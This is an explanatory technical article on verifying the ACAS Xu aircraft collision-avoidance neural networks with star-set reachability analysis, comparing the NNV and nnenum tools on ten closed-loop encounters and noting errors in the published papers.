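# Star-set verification of the ACAS Xu neural networks by Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues

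## ACAS Xu, its neural networks and the question the 2021 paper asked

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes too near, it looks up the situation in a very large table and advises a turn. The table needs more memory than certified aircraft computers usually have, so researchers have trained small neural networks to reproduce it. Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables*, studied how five of these networks steer an aircraft turn by turn. For each of ten encounters, they calculated where the aircraft could go from a whole range of starting positions and found that it always kept a safe distance from the other aircraft.

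The lead author is Diego Manzanas Lopez of Vanderbilt University. The co-authors are Taylor Johnson, also at Vanderbilt; Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University; Hoang-Dung Tran, then at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln; and Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory. Tran contributed mainly to the method. Tran was first author of the 2019 paper *Star-based reachability analysis of deep neural networks*, which describes the star-set technique (a way of following a whole set of inputs through a network at once), and of the paper on NNV, one of the two software tools the group used.

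*Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* appeared at the SciTech Forum of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics in January 2021 as paper AIAA 2021-0995. The preprint and Stony Brook's record of the conference paper both list the five authors above under this title. Vanderbilt's record has the same title but adds a sixth author, Xin Chen. A reworked version, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, came out in the *Journal of Air Transportation* in January 2023, again with five authors.

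### How ACAS Xu chooses a turn

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, the intended successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that large airliners carry. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb or descend. The networks discussed here come from the part of ACAS Xu that advises turning left or right.

In the literature, the aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship and the aircraft it must avoid is called the intruder. The system is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the two aircraft are both less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically. The region the ownship must stay out of is therefore a flat cylinder around the intruder.

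To build the table, the designers modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the aircraft is in some state at each moment, takes one of a few actions, and moves to a next state with a known probability. They then used dynamic programming, a standard way of solving such models, to score every action in every state by its likely consequences. The aim is to avoid collisions with as few disruptive alerts as possible. All this computation happens on the ground, so in flight the system only has to look up the current state in the table and pick the action with the best score.

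A state consists of seven quantities. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance ρ between the aircraft, the angle θ from the ownship's heading to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds. The sixth, τ, is the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and is zero if they are already at the same altitude. The seventh is the previous advisory, which the designers included so that the system would not keep changing its advice.

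ACAS Xu can issue five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed. Weak left and weak right are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are turns at 3 degrees per second. Even the strong turns are gentle, since an aircraft turning at that rate at 600 ft/s flies a circle more than two miles in radius, so an advisory has to come early to be effective.

### From a 2-gigabyte table to 45 networks

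Dynamic programming first produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The developers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the remaining grid had 120 million points with five scores at each, or 600 million numbers. At four bytes per number, that is about 2.4 gigabytes. Modern hardware can easily handle a table this size, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted something that would run on the old ones. They put the practical limit for those computers at around 120 megabytes.

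In 2016, Julian, Jessica Lopez and colleagues described a first neural version in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They trained a single network with seven inputs and about 600,000 parameters, which takes up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly the same score, so a small numerical error can swap them. With the usual squared-error penalty, the network agreed with the table in only 72–74% of the states where the table advises a turn. Agreement rose to 90–94% when the group more heavily penalised errors that made the best advisory look worse or the others look better. Over the whole grid, the network's best advisory still differed from the table's at about 2% of the points.

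The single network was also slow. It took about 50 times as long as a table lookup, which is a problem for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders in the second between two advisories. In 2018, Julian and colleagues therefore trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). The previous advisory and τ determine which network runs, so each network needs only the other five quantities as inputs. Only one small network runs for any given state, and the time per advisory fell slightly below that of the table.

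The 45 networks that verification researchers share have six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, one per advisory. Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This rule is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The first layer has 300 parameters, each of the next five has 2,550 and the output layer has 255, which makes 13,305 per network and just under 600,000 for all 45. The 2018 paper describes slightly smaller networks, with 45 neurons per layer. In the shared networks the lowest output marks the best advisory, whereas the published formula for the table picks the highest score.

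Researchers label each network N with two indices, the first for the previous advisory and the second for τ. The five networks for aircraft at the same altitude are therefore N₁,₁ to N₅,₁. The manuscript of the journal version reverses the indices.

Compressing the table into neural networks did not reduce safety in simulation. Over 10 million random encounters with noisy sensors, Julian and colleagues estimated the probability of an NMAC at 1.451 in 10,000 with the final networks and 1.472 in 10,000 with the table. But they accepted that no number of simulations can guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state. A network gives an answer at every point of a continuous space, so testing individual points always leaves others unchecked, whereas one can in principle check every entry in a finite table.

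### Ten requirements on single answers

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to close that gap with proofs. The Reluplex algorithm searches a chosen range of inputs for one on which a network breaks a stated requirement. If it shows that no such input exists, the requirement holds throughout that range. The group wrote ten requirements for the ACAS Xu networks, which they described as an early prototype, and the requirements became a standard test for verification tools.

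Property 3, a typical example, covers cases where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 ft/s. It requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved that this holds for all 42 networks to which the property applies.

Property 1 concerns the opposite case, an intruder more than ten miles away and far slower than the ownship. It requires that the score for "clear of conflict" not exceed 1,500. Lopez and colleagues object that this bounds a raw number, which depends on how the designers scaled the scores, and does not determine which advisory the network chooses. A network could satisfy property 1 and still advise a strong turn if the strong turn had an even lower score. They would rather require that the network choose "clear of conflict". The objection seems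 right, and property 2 only partly meets it. Property 2 does constrain the ranking, but very weakly, requiring only that "clear of conflict" not be the worst of the five options under the same conditions. Even so, Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues judged the violations acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

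Property 8 requires that, with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of weak left, the network either continue weak left or announce "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which it does neither. The network disagreed with the table at that point, as simulations had already suggested. The group treated this as a fault and planned to retrain the network.

Property 9 covers a case where the previous advisory was weak right and a slow intruder is now close, slightly to the right of the ownship's nose and heading the other way. The formal definition by Katz and colleagues requires strong left, which makes geometric sense because it turns the ownship away from the intruder. The table of properties in the 2021 preprint gives strong right instead, although the text beneath it gives strong left. The journal manuscript has the same error. Both versions of the table also omit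 the word "never" from property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large.

The remaining four properties are simpler. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" when a slower aircraft is close ahead (property 4). It must advise "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left (property 5) and "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant (properties 6 and 10).

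### Why these properties do not show that aircraft stay apart

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that each constrains the network's output at one instant for a range of inputs. A closed-loop property constrains the path that results from repeating a cycle in which a network advises, the aircraft turns and the geometry changes.

Property 3 shows that a network can provably meet a sensible requirement without preventing an NMAC. The aircraft in it approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, the strongest available turn moves the ownship sideways by roughly 22 ft. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, an NMAC follows whatever the network advises. Safety therefore depends on whether the earlier advisories would have let the aircraft get into that position.

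Two systems that broadly agree can still lead to different outcomes if one alerts earlier. In one simulated encounter described by Julian and colleagues, the neural version alerted seven seconds before the lookup table did, early enough to avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Checking single outputs would reveal a disagreement at a few points, but not which system's output was dangerous. Conversely, the networks' violations of property 2 may never bring two aircraft together.

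Each advisory becomes the "previous advisory" at the next step and determines which network runs then. Six of the ten properties concern one network each, and the other four apply to many networks but test them one at a time. The networks could therefore satisfy all ten properties even if one produced a left-turn advisory and the next cancelled it.

Katz and colleagues recognized the limitation and proposed checking, as future work, that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. Five years later, Bak and Tran (2022) wrote in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* that most work in the field still dealt only with open-loop properties.

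Lopez and colleagues studied the closed-loop question in the simplest case, where two aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed. The vertical condition for an NMAC is then always met, so safety requires that ρ stay at or above 500 ft throughout the encounter from every starting position in a given set. This case uses only the five networks for τ = 0, with a new advisory every 2 seconds. The networks receive the exact positions of both aircraft, whereas the real system works from noisy sensor readings and weighs several possible states. Even this simplified problem is harder than verifying any of the ten properties, because different starting positions in the same set can lead to different advisories, and each advisory puts the aircraft on a different path and determines which network computes the next advisory.

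## How star sets follow the networks and the aircraft

A program can check a whole range of starting positions at once by storing the range as one geometric object and calculating how the network and the aircraft's motion change it. The result is a reachable set, which contains every state or output that the starting range can lead to. If no part of the reachable set is unsafe, every starting point in the range is safe. Lopez and colleagues used star sets, or stars for short, for this purpose.

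### The star set and its two exact operations

A star consists of a centre c, some basis vectors that form the columns of a matrix V, and linear constraints on a list of weights α. It contains every point

x = c + Vα, where Cα ≤ d.

Each row of C, with the matching entry of d, gives one inequality. For example, if two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between -1 and 1, their possible values form a square. Its centre is (0, 0), its basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and four inequalities keep both weights between -1 and 1. Despite their name, stars with linear constraints are convex, meaning they have no dents, and they can represent any bounded convex polyhedron in any number of dimensions.

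A network layer first multiplies its inputs by a matrix W and adds a vector b, which together make an affine map. Substituting the formula for x gives

Wx + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

Applying a linear map to a star gives another star, with a new centre and new basis vectors but the same constraints. The step is exact and requires only a matrix multiplication.

The other operation, which is also exact, keeps only the part of a star that lies in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. If the half-space is Hx ≤ g, substituting x = c + Vα gives (HV)α ≤ g - Hc. The star keeps its centre and basis and gains this constraint on its weights α.

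Programs more often describe a polyhedron by its faces. That makes cutting easy, but applying a layer's weights is slow because the program must repeatedly convert between a list of faces and a list of corners. In tests reported in *Star-based reachability analysis of deep neural networks*, the exact star method was on average more than 70 times faster than an equivalent polyhedron method.

### One neuron, exactly and approximately

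After the affine map, each hidden neuron applies the ReLU rule, which turns negative values into zero. No single affine map can do this, since the rule has a kink at zero.

On the square above, a neuron that computes z = x₁ + 0.5x₂ gets values from -1.5 to 1.5. The exact method splits the star at z = 0. One piece adds the constraint α₁ + 0.5α₂ ≥ 0, and the neuron outputs z there. The other adds α₁ + 0.5α₂ ≤ 0, and the neuron outputs 0. Setting a coordinate to zero is an affine map, so both pieces are still stars, and together they contain exactly the reachable outputs.

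If a neuron's value z has the same sign throughout the star, the program doesn't need to cut the star. It therefore first finds the range of z by linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints.

The drawback is that the number of stars can double at each neuron, so a network with 300 hidden neurons could in theory produce 2³⁰⁰ stars, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The actual number is far lower because most neurons do not change sign within a given star, and the stars shrink as the method cuts them.

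The approximate method keeps a single star. It adds a new variable y for the neuron's output, with three constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ 0.5z + 0.75

The third constraint is the line joining the two ends of the ReLU graph, (-1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1.5). For a general range from l to u, the line is y = u(z - l)/(u - l). The three constraints enclose a triangle that contains the whole graph, so the star includes every actual output.

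However, the approximate star can include points that the neuron cannot produce. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. Suppose the unsafe outcome is that z lies within 0.1 of zero while y is above 0.5. This can never happen, since y is at most 0.1 for those values of z, but the approximate star contains such points, so the method can only report that the answer is unknown. The error also carries into later layers, where it widens the ranges and so enlarges the triangles.

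In return, the star's description grows slowly, because each neuron adds at most one variable and three constraints. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, and each input's range takes two constraints, so the final star has at most 305 variables and 910 constraints.

Other approximate methods enclose the ReLU graph more loosely. The zonotope method uses a parallelogram, and the abstract-domain method uses a triangle with only one of the two lower bounds. In the example above, both shapes have twice the area of the star method's triangle.

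If part of an output star is unsafe, the exact method can also recover every input that leads to it. Its cuts add constraints but no new variables, so the weights that describe an output point also identify the input that produced it. In a demonstration on network N₂,₈, *Star-based reachability analysis of deep neural networks* reports 421 output stars, of which 60 reached a region defined as unsafe. Constructing the complete set of inputs that lead to that region took about a second. A single counterexample would show that the network can fail, but not how much of the input range is affected.

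### Results on single networks

Much of the exact method's early speed came from parallel computing, since different processor cores can work on different stars. Checking property 3 on N₂,₈ took 790 seconds on one core, compared with 653 seconds for Reluplex. On ten cores it took 80 seconds.

In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested improved versions of both star methods on all 45 networks, using four cores of a desktop computer. They checked properties 3 and 4, which forbid "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead. The table shows the number of networks for which each method proved the property, found a violation or could not decide, and the total time for all 45.

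| Method | Property 3: proved / violated / undecided | Time (s) | Property 4: proved / violated / undecided | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star | 42 / 3 / 0 | 1,371 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 470 |
| Approximate star | 29 / 0 / 16 | 52 | 32 / 0 / 13 | 19 |
| Zonotope | 2 / 0 / 43 | 3 | 1 / 0 / 44 | 5 |
| Reluplex | 42 / 3 / 0 | 28,454 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 11,880 |
| ReluVal | 42 / 3 / 0 | 416 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 27 |

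The three violations of property 3 are in networks N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉, which the original definition of the property leaves out. These networks handle cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least 60 seconds, so advising no turn is reasonable. The approximate method cannot prove a violation, so these three are among its 16 undecided cases. The property holds for the other 13, but the approximation was too loose to prove it. The same is true of ten networks for property 4.

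The exact star method was about 20 times faster than Reluplex on property 3, but ReluVal, another complete method, was three times as fast as the exact star method on that property and 17 times as fast on property 4. ReluVal tracks ranges of values as formulas in the inputs and splits the input range where necessary. It also settled every case.

The approximate star method uses a tighter shape at each neuron than the abstract-domain method, but this did not always give a better result. The abstract-domain method proved property 3 for N₁,₁, N₁,₂ and N₁,₃, which the approximate star method left undecided. Over all 45 networks, the approximate star method proved the property for 29 and the abstract-domain method for 19.

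Some networks were much harder to verify than others. For property 3, the exact method apparently produced 88 output stars for N₅,₇ and 70,631 for N₁,₁. N₁,₁ took 398.5 seconds, over a quarter of the total for all 45 networks. It is also one of the five networks in the closed-loop study, and the approximate method proved property 3 for only one of those five, N₃,₁. Approximation alone was therefore too loose for four of the five networks even on a single decision, and a closed-loop check has to follow many decisions in a row.

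Tran and colleagues left properties 1 and 2 out of their published comparison, partly because of the long run times. These properties allow the intruder to be in any direction and on any heading, and more neurons change sign over such a wide input range. A later evaluation, *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), gave each experiment up to 48 hours. The exact analysis of property 2 still ran out of time on three networks, and the approximate analysis succeeded on only some of them.

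### Where the star tools stood in 2026

Verification tools have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a contest in which 13 tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost. Its ACAS Xu section had 186 problems, which covered properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Each tool had 116 seconds per problem.

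α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186 cases, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. NNV solved 177 and came seventh in this section. It found all 47 counterexamples but failed to prove nine of the true properties. The closed-loop study's other tool, Stanley Bak's Python program nnenum, solved 183 but came eighth because the judges deducted 150 points for one incorrect or unsupported answer.

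In the main ranking, which covered 24 sets of problems, NNV came fifth and nnenum eleventh. nnenum entered only about half of the sets and received 58 such penalties, so its rank is a poor measure of how well stars work on small networks like these.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation, which carries linear upper and lower bounds on the neurons' values through the network instead of storing a whole reachable set. If the bounds are too loose to settle a question, the program splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, which is called branch and bound. Graphics processors can handle many cases at once. Ladner and colleagues conclude that tools of this kind perform best, as they had the year before.

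Stars are still part of a leading tool, Vibecheck, which came second. It combines them with bound propagation and several other techniques. Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

### Around the closed loop

All 186 problems are open-loop. To check an encounter, a program has to alternate between the network and the motion of the aircraft. Lopez and colleagues did this in a loop that begins with a set of possible aircraft states and a previous advisory:

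1. Move the set forward by one control step, with the ownship turning as the current advisory directs.
2. Check whether the distance ρ falls below 500 ft anywhere in the set.
3. Convert the aircraft states into inputs for a network.
4. Choose the network that matches the previous advisory.
5. Compute the set of scores that the network can produce.
6. Find every advisory that could have the lowest score, then return to step 1 with each of them.

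The motion model treats each aircraft as a point flying at constant speed v with heading ψ. Its position changes at the rates v cos ψ and v sin ψ, and its heading changes at the turn rate that the advisory sets. The sine and cosine make this motion non-affine, so a star cannot follow it exactly. Lopez and colleagues point out that exact reachability is undecidable for nonlinear equations in general, meaning that no program can answer every such question. NNV therefore computes an over-approximation, and nnenum uses a local linear model of the motion.

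The distance check depends on what happens during a control step as well as at its end. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 600 ft/s each get 2,400 ft closer in two seconds, so they could pass within 500 ft between two decisions. NNV can cover this time because it computes the motion in slices of 0.05 seconds. If an over-approximated set stays clear, every path inside it is safe, but if the set comes within 500 ft, the program marks the encounter as unsafe, which may be a false alarm.

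The conversion in step 3 is also nonlinear. The program computes the distance with Pythagoras's theorem. It computes the intruder's direction with an inverse tangent, then subtracts the ownship's heading. Angles must stay between -180 and 180 degrees, so nnenum splits any set that crosses this limit. Otherwise, the set would contain nearly identical directions with very different values. Rescaling the five inputs to the units that the networks expect is an affine map, which can be applied to stars exactly.

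Step 6 requires knowing how the scores relate to each other, as well as the range of each. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores between 10 and 12, and "weak left" scores exactly one point more at every point of the set. "Weak left" can then never be the lowest, but the ranges alone cannot rule it out because 10 to 12 overlaps with 11 to 13. A star can preserve the relationship because the same weights determine both scores. Adding the constraint that the "weak left" score be no higher than the "clear of conflict" score leaves an empty star, which rules "weak left" out.

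If the output star is approximate, some of the remaining advisories may not actually be possible. Following them doesn't invalidate a proof of safety, but it adds computation and may cause false alarms.

### Why each set needs its own advisory

If the network could advise either weak left or weak right somewhere in the current set, the next step produces two sets of aircraft states, one for each turn. The program must record which advisory led to which set, because the previous advisory determines the next network. If it kept sets and advisories in separate lists, it would have to try every combination. For example, it would run the network for "previous advisory weak right" on aircraft that had just turned left, and then apply advisories that no aircraft in that set could receive. The result would still contain every real path, but also many impossible ones, any of which might pass too close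 to the intruder.

Lopez and colleagues added a record to NNV that links each advisory to the set it came from. In their example of how this reduces computation, every set allows two advisories at each step. They assume that without the record, the program soon has all five advisories on its list and applies each one to every set. The table shows how many sets of aircraft states the program must then compute at each step.

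| Step | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 50 | 8 |
| 5 | 250 | 16 |
| 6 | 1,250 | 32 |
| 10 | 781,250 | 512 |

From the third step on, the number of sets grows fivefold per step without pairing and twofold with it. The size of the saving depends on all five advisories occurring. If only the same two ever occurred, both counts would double at each step and be equal, though pairing would still exclude the impossible combinations.

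Even with pairing, 512 sets after ten steps would become more than 500,000 after twenty if every set kept allowing two advisories. Cutting a set wherever the advisory changes helps limit this growth. nnenum first uses a quick approximation to check whether more than one advisory is possible. If so, it switches to exact analysis and splits the set into pieces that each lead to a single advisory. Lopez and colleagues explain that this splitting limits itself because smaller pieces are less likely to need another split later.

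NNV's published algorithm records only each advisory and the set it came from. It then appears to move the whole set under each possible advisory, including positions from which the network would never issue that advisory. This is still valid for proving safety, but the sets are larger than necessary, so NNV has to divide the starting area into smaller parts before the analysis begins.

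## The ten encounters, the results and the run times

Lopez and colleagues deliberately kept the encounters they ran through this loop simple. They used only five of the 45 networks and assumed constant speeds, exact sensing, an intruder that flies straight and does nothing to avoid a collision, and an ownship that follows each advisory at once.

Tran and colleagues chose a 2-second interval between advisories as a compromise, because more frequent advisories might make the aircraft switch back and forth, while less frequent ones might lead to crashes. Other closed-loop studies of the same networks use 1 second. At that interval the networks would run at different points along the path and could issue a different sequence of advisories, so a proof for 2 seconds does not apply to 1 second.

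### From positions to network inputs

Six variables describe the motion: an x position, a y position and a heading for each aircraft. The networks need the distance and two relative angles instead:

ρ = √((x_int − x_own)² + (y_int − y_own)²)

θ = 2 arctan((y_int − y_own) / (x_int − x_own + ρ)) − ψ_own

ψ = ψ_int − ψ_own

Many verification tools cannot handle such formulas directly. For NNV, Lopez and colleagues therefore differentiated them and added ρ, θ and ψ to the model as three more variables with their own rates of change. The distance, for example, changes at the rate

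dρ/dt = (Δx · Δẋ + Δy · Δẏ) / ρ,

where Δ stands for the intruder's value minus the ownship's and a dot marks a rate of change. NNV thus works with nine nonlinear equations. nnenum keeps the original six variables and calculates the other three from them afterwards.

Irfan, Julian and colleagues avoided this awkward conversion in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They trained networks for a related small-drone system directly on x and y positions, partly to make closed-loop analysis easier. Those networks are also smaller, with five hidden layers of 30 neurons.

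### Ten encounters, nearly all on a collision course

Lopez and colleagues designed the encounters to end in a collision if neither aircraft turned. They picked the intruder's speed, distance and direction from lists of values, spreading the choices over the ranges, and then calculated the heading and ownship speed that would cause the collision.

| Encounter | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Distance ρ (ft) | Intruder's direction θ | Relative heading ψ (rad) |
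|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Abeam | 1,050 | 954.6 | 43,736 | 90° left | −0.4296 |
| Intruder Tail Chase | 900 | 462.6 | 43,736 | behind | 0 |
| Right Gaining | 200 | 100 | 43,736 | 135° right | 0.3617 |
| Left Gaining | 600 | 204.9 | 43,736 | 135° left | −0.5415 |
| Left Closing | 300 | 362.3 | 43,736 | 45° left | −0.2379 |
| Right Abeam | 750 | 609.3 | 43,736 | 90° right | 0.6226 |
| Right Isosceles | 1,145 | 1,145.9 | 87,472 | 67.5° right | 0.7835 |
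| Right Closing | 450 | 636.2 | 43,736 | 45° right | 0.7577 |
| Ownship Tail Chase | 60 | 497.4 | 43,736 | ahead | 0 |
| Head On | 600 | 600 | 120,000 | ahead | π |

In the Left Abeam encounter, the intruder's heading ψ and the ownship's speed follow from the two aircraft meeting after 100 seconds. The ownship starts at the origin and flies along the y axis, and the intruder starts 43,736 ft to its left. The intruder flies 105,000 ft in 100 seconds and must cover 43,736 ft sideways to reach the ownship's track, so sin |ψ| = 43,736 / 105,000 and |ψ| = 0.4296 radians, or about 25 degrees. The angle is negative because the intruder's heading is clockwise from the ownship's. The intruder also moves 105,000 × cos 0.4296 = 95,460 ft forward. The ownship must cover the same distance in the same time, which requires a speed of 954.6 ft/s.

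For any direction θ and time to collision T, the same reasoning gives

sin |ψ| = ρ sin |θ| / (v_int T) and v_own = v_int cos ψ + (ρ cos θ) / T.

With T = 100 seconds, these formulas reproduce eight of the ten rows. The exceptions are Left Closing and Right Gaining, where the intruder is too slow to cover the required 30,926 ft sideways in that time. The headings in those two rows correspond to a collision after about 437 seconds.

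The ownship speed for Left Closing then agrees with the formula, but the speed for Right Gaining does not. The formula gives about 116 ft/s, whereas both versions of the paper print 100. At 100 ft/s, the two aircraft would pass roughly 4,500 ft apart if neither turned, which is nine times the NMAC distance. The intruder's speed of 200 ft/s is also missing from the published list of speeds, and 100 ft/s is the lowest ownship speed in the paper, so someone may have adjusted this row by hand. Right Gaining therefore tests whether the networks turn a safe encounter into a dangerous one, and hardly tests whether they can prevent a collision.

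A weak turn at 1,145 ft/s, the highest speed considered, has a radius of 43,736 ft and a diameter of 87,472 ft. Head On starts farther away than that diameter, outside the paper's own range of distances. Head On and Right Isosceles both start beyond 60,760 ft, the limit of the system's operating range according to Bak and Tran.

Head On is the only encounter in which the aircraft fly in opposite directions. US rules assign different cruising altitudes to eastbound and westbound traffic, so such aircraft are normally at least 1,000 ft apart vertically. The ten cases are a sample, and Lopez and colleagues do not claim they cover every possible encounter. Outside verification research, MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, simulates Left Abeam in its software documentation.

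### What the tools found in 2021 and 2023

In the 2021 paper, Lopez and colleagues gave the two tools very different tasks. For NNV, they moved each encounter forward to a point where the system would still advise "clear of conflict" for at least two more control steps, then varied the ownship's position by 100 ft in each direction. For nnenum, they varied the ownship's original position by 5,000 ft to either side and 200 ft forwards or backwards. That region covers 4 million square feet, 100 times the area of NNV's.

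Both tools found all ten encounters safe, but in Intruder Tail Chase, NNV could handle only sideways uncertainty. When the position varied in both directions, the sets kept splitting until the computer ran out of memory. The group also rotated each encounter on the map. This makes no difference to the networks, which receive only relative positions and headings, but it can affect NNV's approximations. The paper has no table of run times.

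For the journal version, Lopez and colleagues ran both tools on the larger region, and both again found every encounter safe. nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter on average, and NNV took 140,819 seconds, or 39 hours. All ten would take nnenum about half an hour and NNV about 16 days. nnenum was roughly 800 times faster, which is just under three orders of magnitude, not the "about 4 orders of magnitude" stated in the conclusion of the journal manuscript.

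The larger region is less demanding than its size suggests, because many of its starting positions are not on a collision course. In the two abeam encounters, the aircraft approach each other exactly sideways, so shifting the ownship's starting position left or right changes only the time of the collision, and every starting position would lead to an NMAC if the ownship never turned. In the tail chases and Head On, shifting it far enough sideways makes the aircraft miss, so only the middle 10% of the region leads to an NMAC. That share is about 14% for Left Gaining, Left Closing and Right Closing, 26% for Right Isosceles and almost zero for Right Gaining. The other starting positions still matter because a bad advisory could steer the ownship into the intruder's path.

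In the seven encounters where the intruder comes from one side, the ownship turns towards the other side. In Right Closing, it begins turning left after flying about 25,000 ft, when the aircraft are still about 26,500 ft apart and a minute from collision. After a few weak and strong left turns, the system returns to "clear of conflict".

In Head On, the ownship flies straight for about 30,000 ft and then makes only weak right turns. By then the distance between the aircraft has fallen to about 60,000 ft, so the first turn comes almost as soon as the intruder enters the operating range. In Ownship Tail Chase, the ownship also favours right turns, turning left only if it starts more than about 2,000 ft to the left of the intruder's track. When the intruder is behind, the ownship turns left if it starts left of the centre line and right if it starts right of it.

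### Why NNV needed 39 hours

Lopez and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two differences between the tools. Because NNV divides the starting region in advance, it has to follow every small part through the whole encounter. nnenum splits the region only as needed, so it spends very little time on long stretches in which every starting position gets the same advisory.

The tools also calculate the aircraft's motion differently. NNV passes its nine nonlinear equations to CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that computes sets guaranteed to contain every solution. With the 0.05-second time slices used in 2021, a 100-second encounter takes 2,000 such computations for each part of the region, and more whenever the path branches. nnenum simulates the motion numerically within each set and uses the results to build an affine map, which it can apply to the whole star at once. The journal version does not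 separate the effect of the motion calculation from that of splitting, so it is unclear how much NNV would gain from better splitting alone.

### How strong is nnenum's guarantee?

An affine map built from simulations is approximate, so to prove a result, the program would have to bound the map's error and enlarge its sets to cover it. Neither version of the paper gives such a bound. In the 2021 version, Tran and colleagues argue that the map is accurate because splitting keeps the sets small, and they note that the computed sets look like the simulated paths. This is good evidence of accuracy, but it does not provide the "formal guarantees" that the journal version attributes to both tools. Bak and Tran later described both analyses as sound, meaning that they never classify an unsafe encounter as safe, but did not address this error.

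The geometry of these encounters limits how large the error can be. Only the ownship's starting position is uncertain, so every aircraft in a set has the same speed and heading. As long as they receive the same advisories, they also turn together. The set therefore moves without changing shape, and an affine map can describe that motion exactly. Bak and Tran showed that the motion within one control step is linear even when speeds and headings vary, if the model tracks each aircraft's x and y velocities instead of its heading.

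Only the conversion to distances and angles remains nonlinear. If a set extends a distance w to either side of the line between the aircraft, a linear formula for their separation can be wrong by up to about w²/(2ρ). At the start of a tail chase, with w = 5,000 ft and ρ = 43,736 ft, this is 286 ft. Once splitting has reduced w to 500 ft, the error is about 3 ft. Such an error can assign the wrong advisory to some starting positions near the boundary between two advisories.

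Lopez and colleagues report that the ownship always stays much farther from the intruder than the NMAC distance, so an error of a few feet is unlikely to hide a collision. Still, nnenum's results are best read as very thorough numerical evidence. It is more reasonable to call NNV's results proofs, because its method encloses the nonlinear motion, including between control steps, while the published nnenum sets show the ownship only at those steps.

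### Two encounters where the tools disagree

NNV and nnenum should follow nearly the same path from the same starting position. Lopez and colleagues checked this by simulating 1,000 random starting positions per encounter with each tool. In seven encounters, the two tools' positions for the ownship differed by less than a hundred-millionth of a foot, and in Left Abeam they differed by about a quarter of a foot on average. In Intruder Tail Chase, the average sideways difference was 243 ft and the maximum was about 1,100 ft. In Head On, the average was 72 ft and the maximum was 271 ft.

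In both encounters, the difference begins at a single control step where the tools issue different advisories. At the first such step in Head On, nnenum finds only "clear of conflict", while NNV also finds "weak right" near the middle of the set. Individual simulations differ as well, which a looser approximation in NNV cannot explain, although it could produce an extra advisory in the reachable sets. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the cause may be different equation solvers or small differences in how the tools implement the aircraft model.

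Angle handling is another possible cause. Head On and Intruder Tail Chase are the only two encounters in which an input angle starts at the 180-degree limit, where a small rounding difference can give the network a very different input. This fits Head On well, since the relative heading stays at the limit until the ownship turns. It fits Intruder Tail Chase less well, because the tools disagree there on both sides of the centre line, including at positions where the angle is clearly on one side of the limit.

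Both tools found both encounters safe, so that conclusion does not depend on which tool is right. But a proof applies only to the model that the program analyses, and these two programs, built for the same model, sometimes produced different flights.

### Would simulation have done as well?

Lopez and colleagues also compared the run times with Monte Carlo simulation, which tests randomly chosen starting positions one at a time. They calculated that one could run 0.13 simulations per square foot of the starting region in the time nnenum takes to analyze an encounter, and 114 in the time NNV takes. The region covers 4 million square feet, so the totals per encounter are about 520,000 simulations for nnenum and 456 million for NNV.

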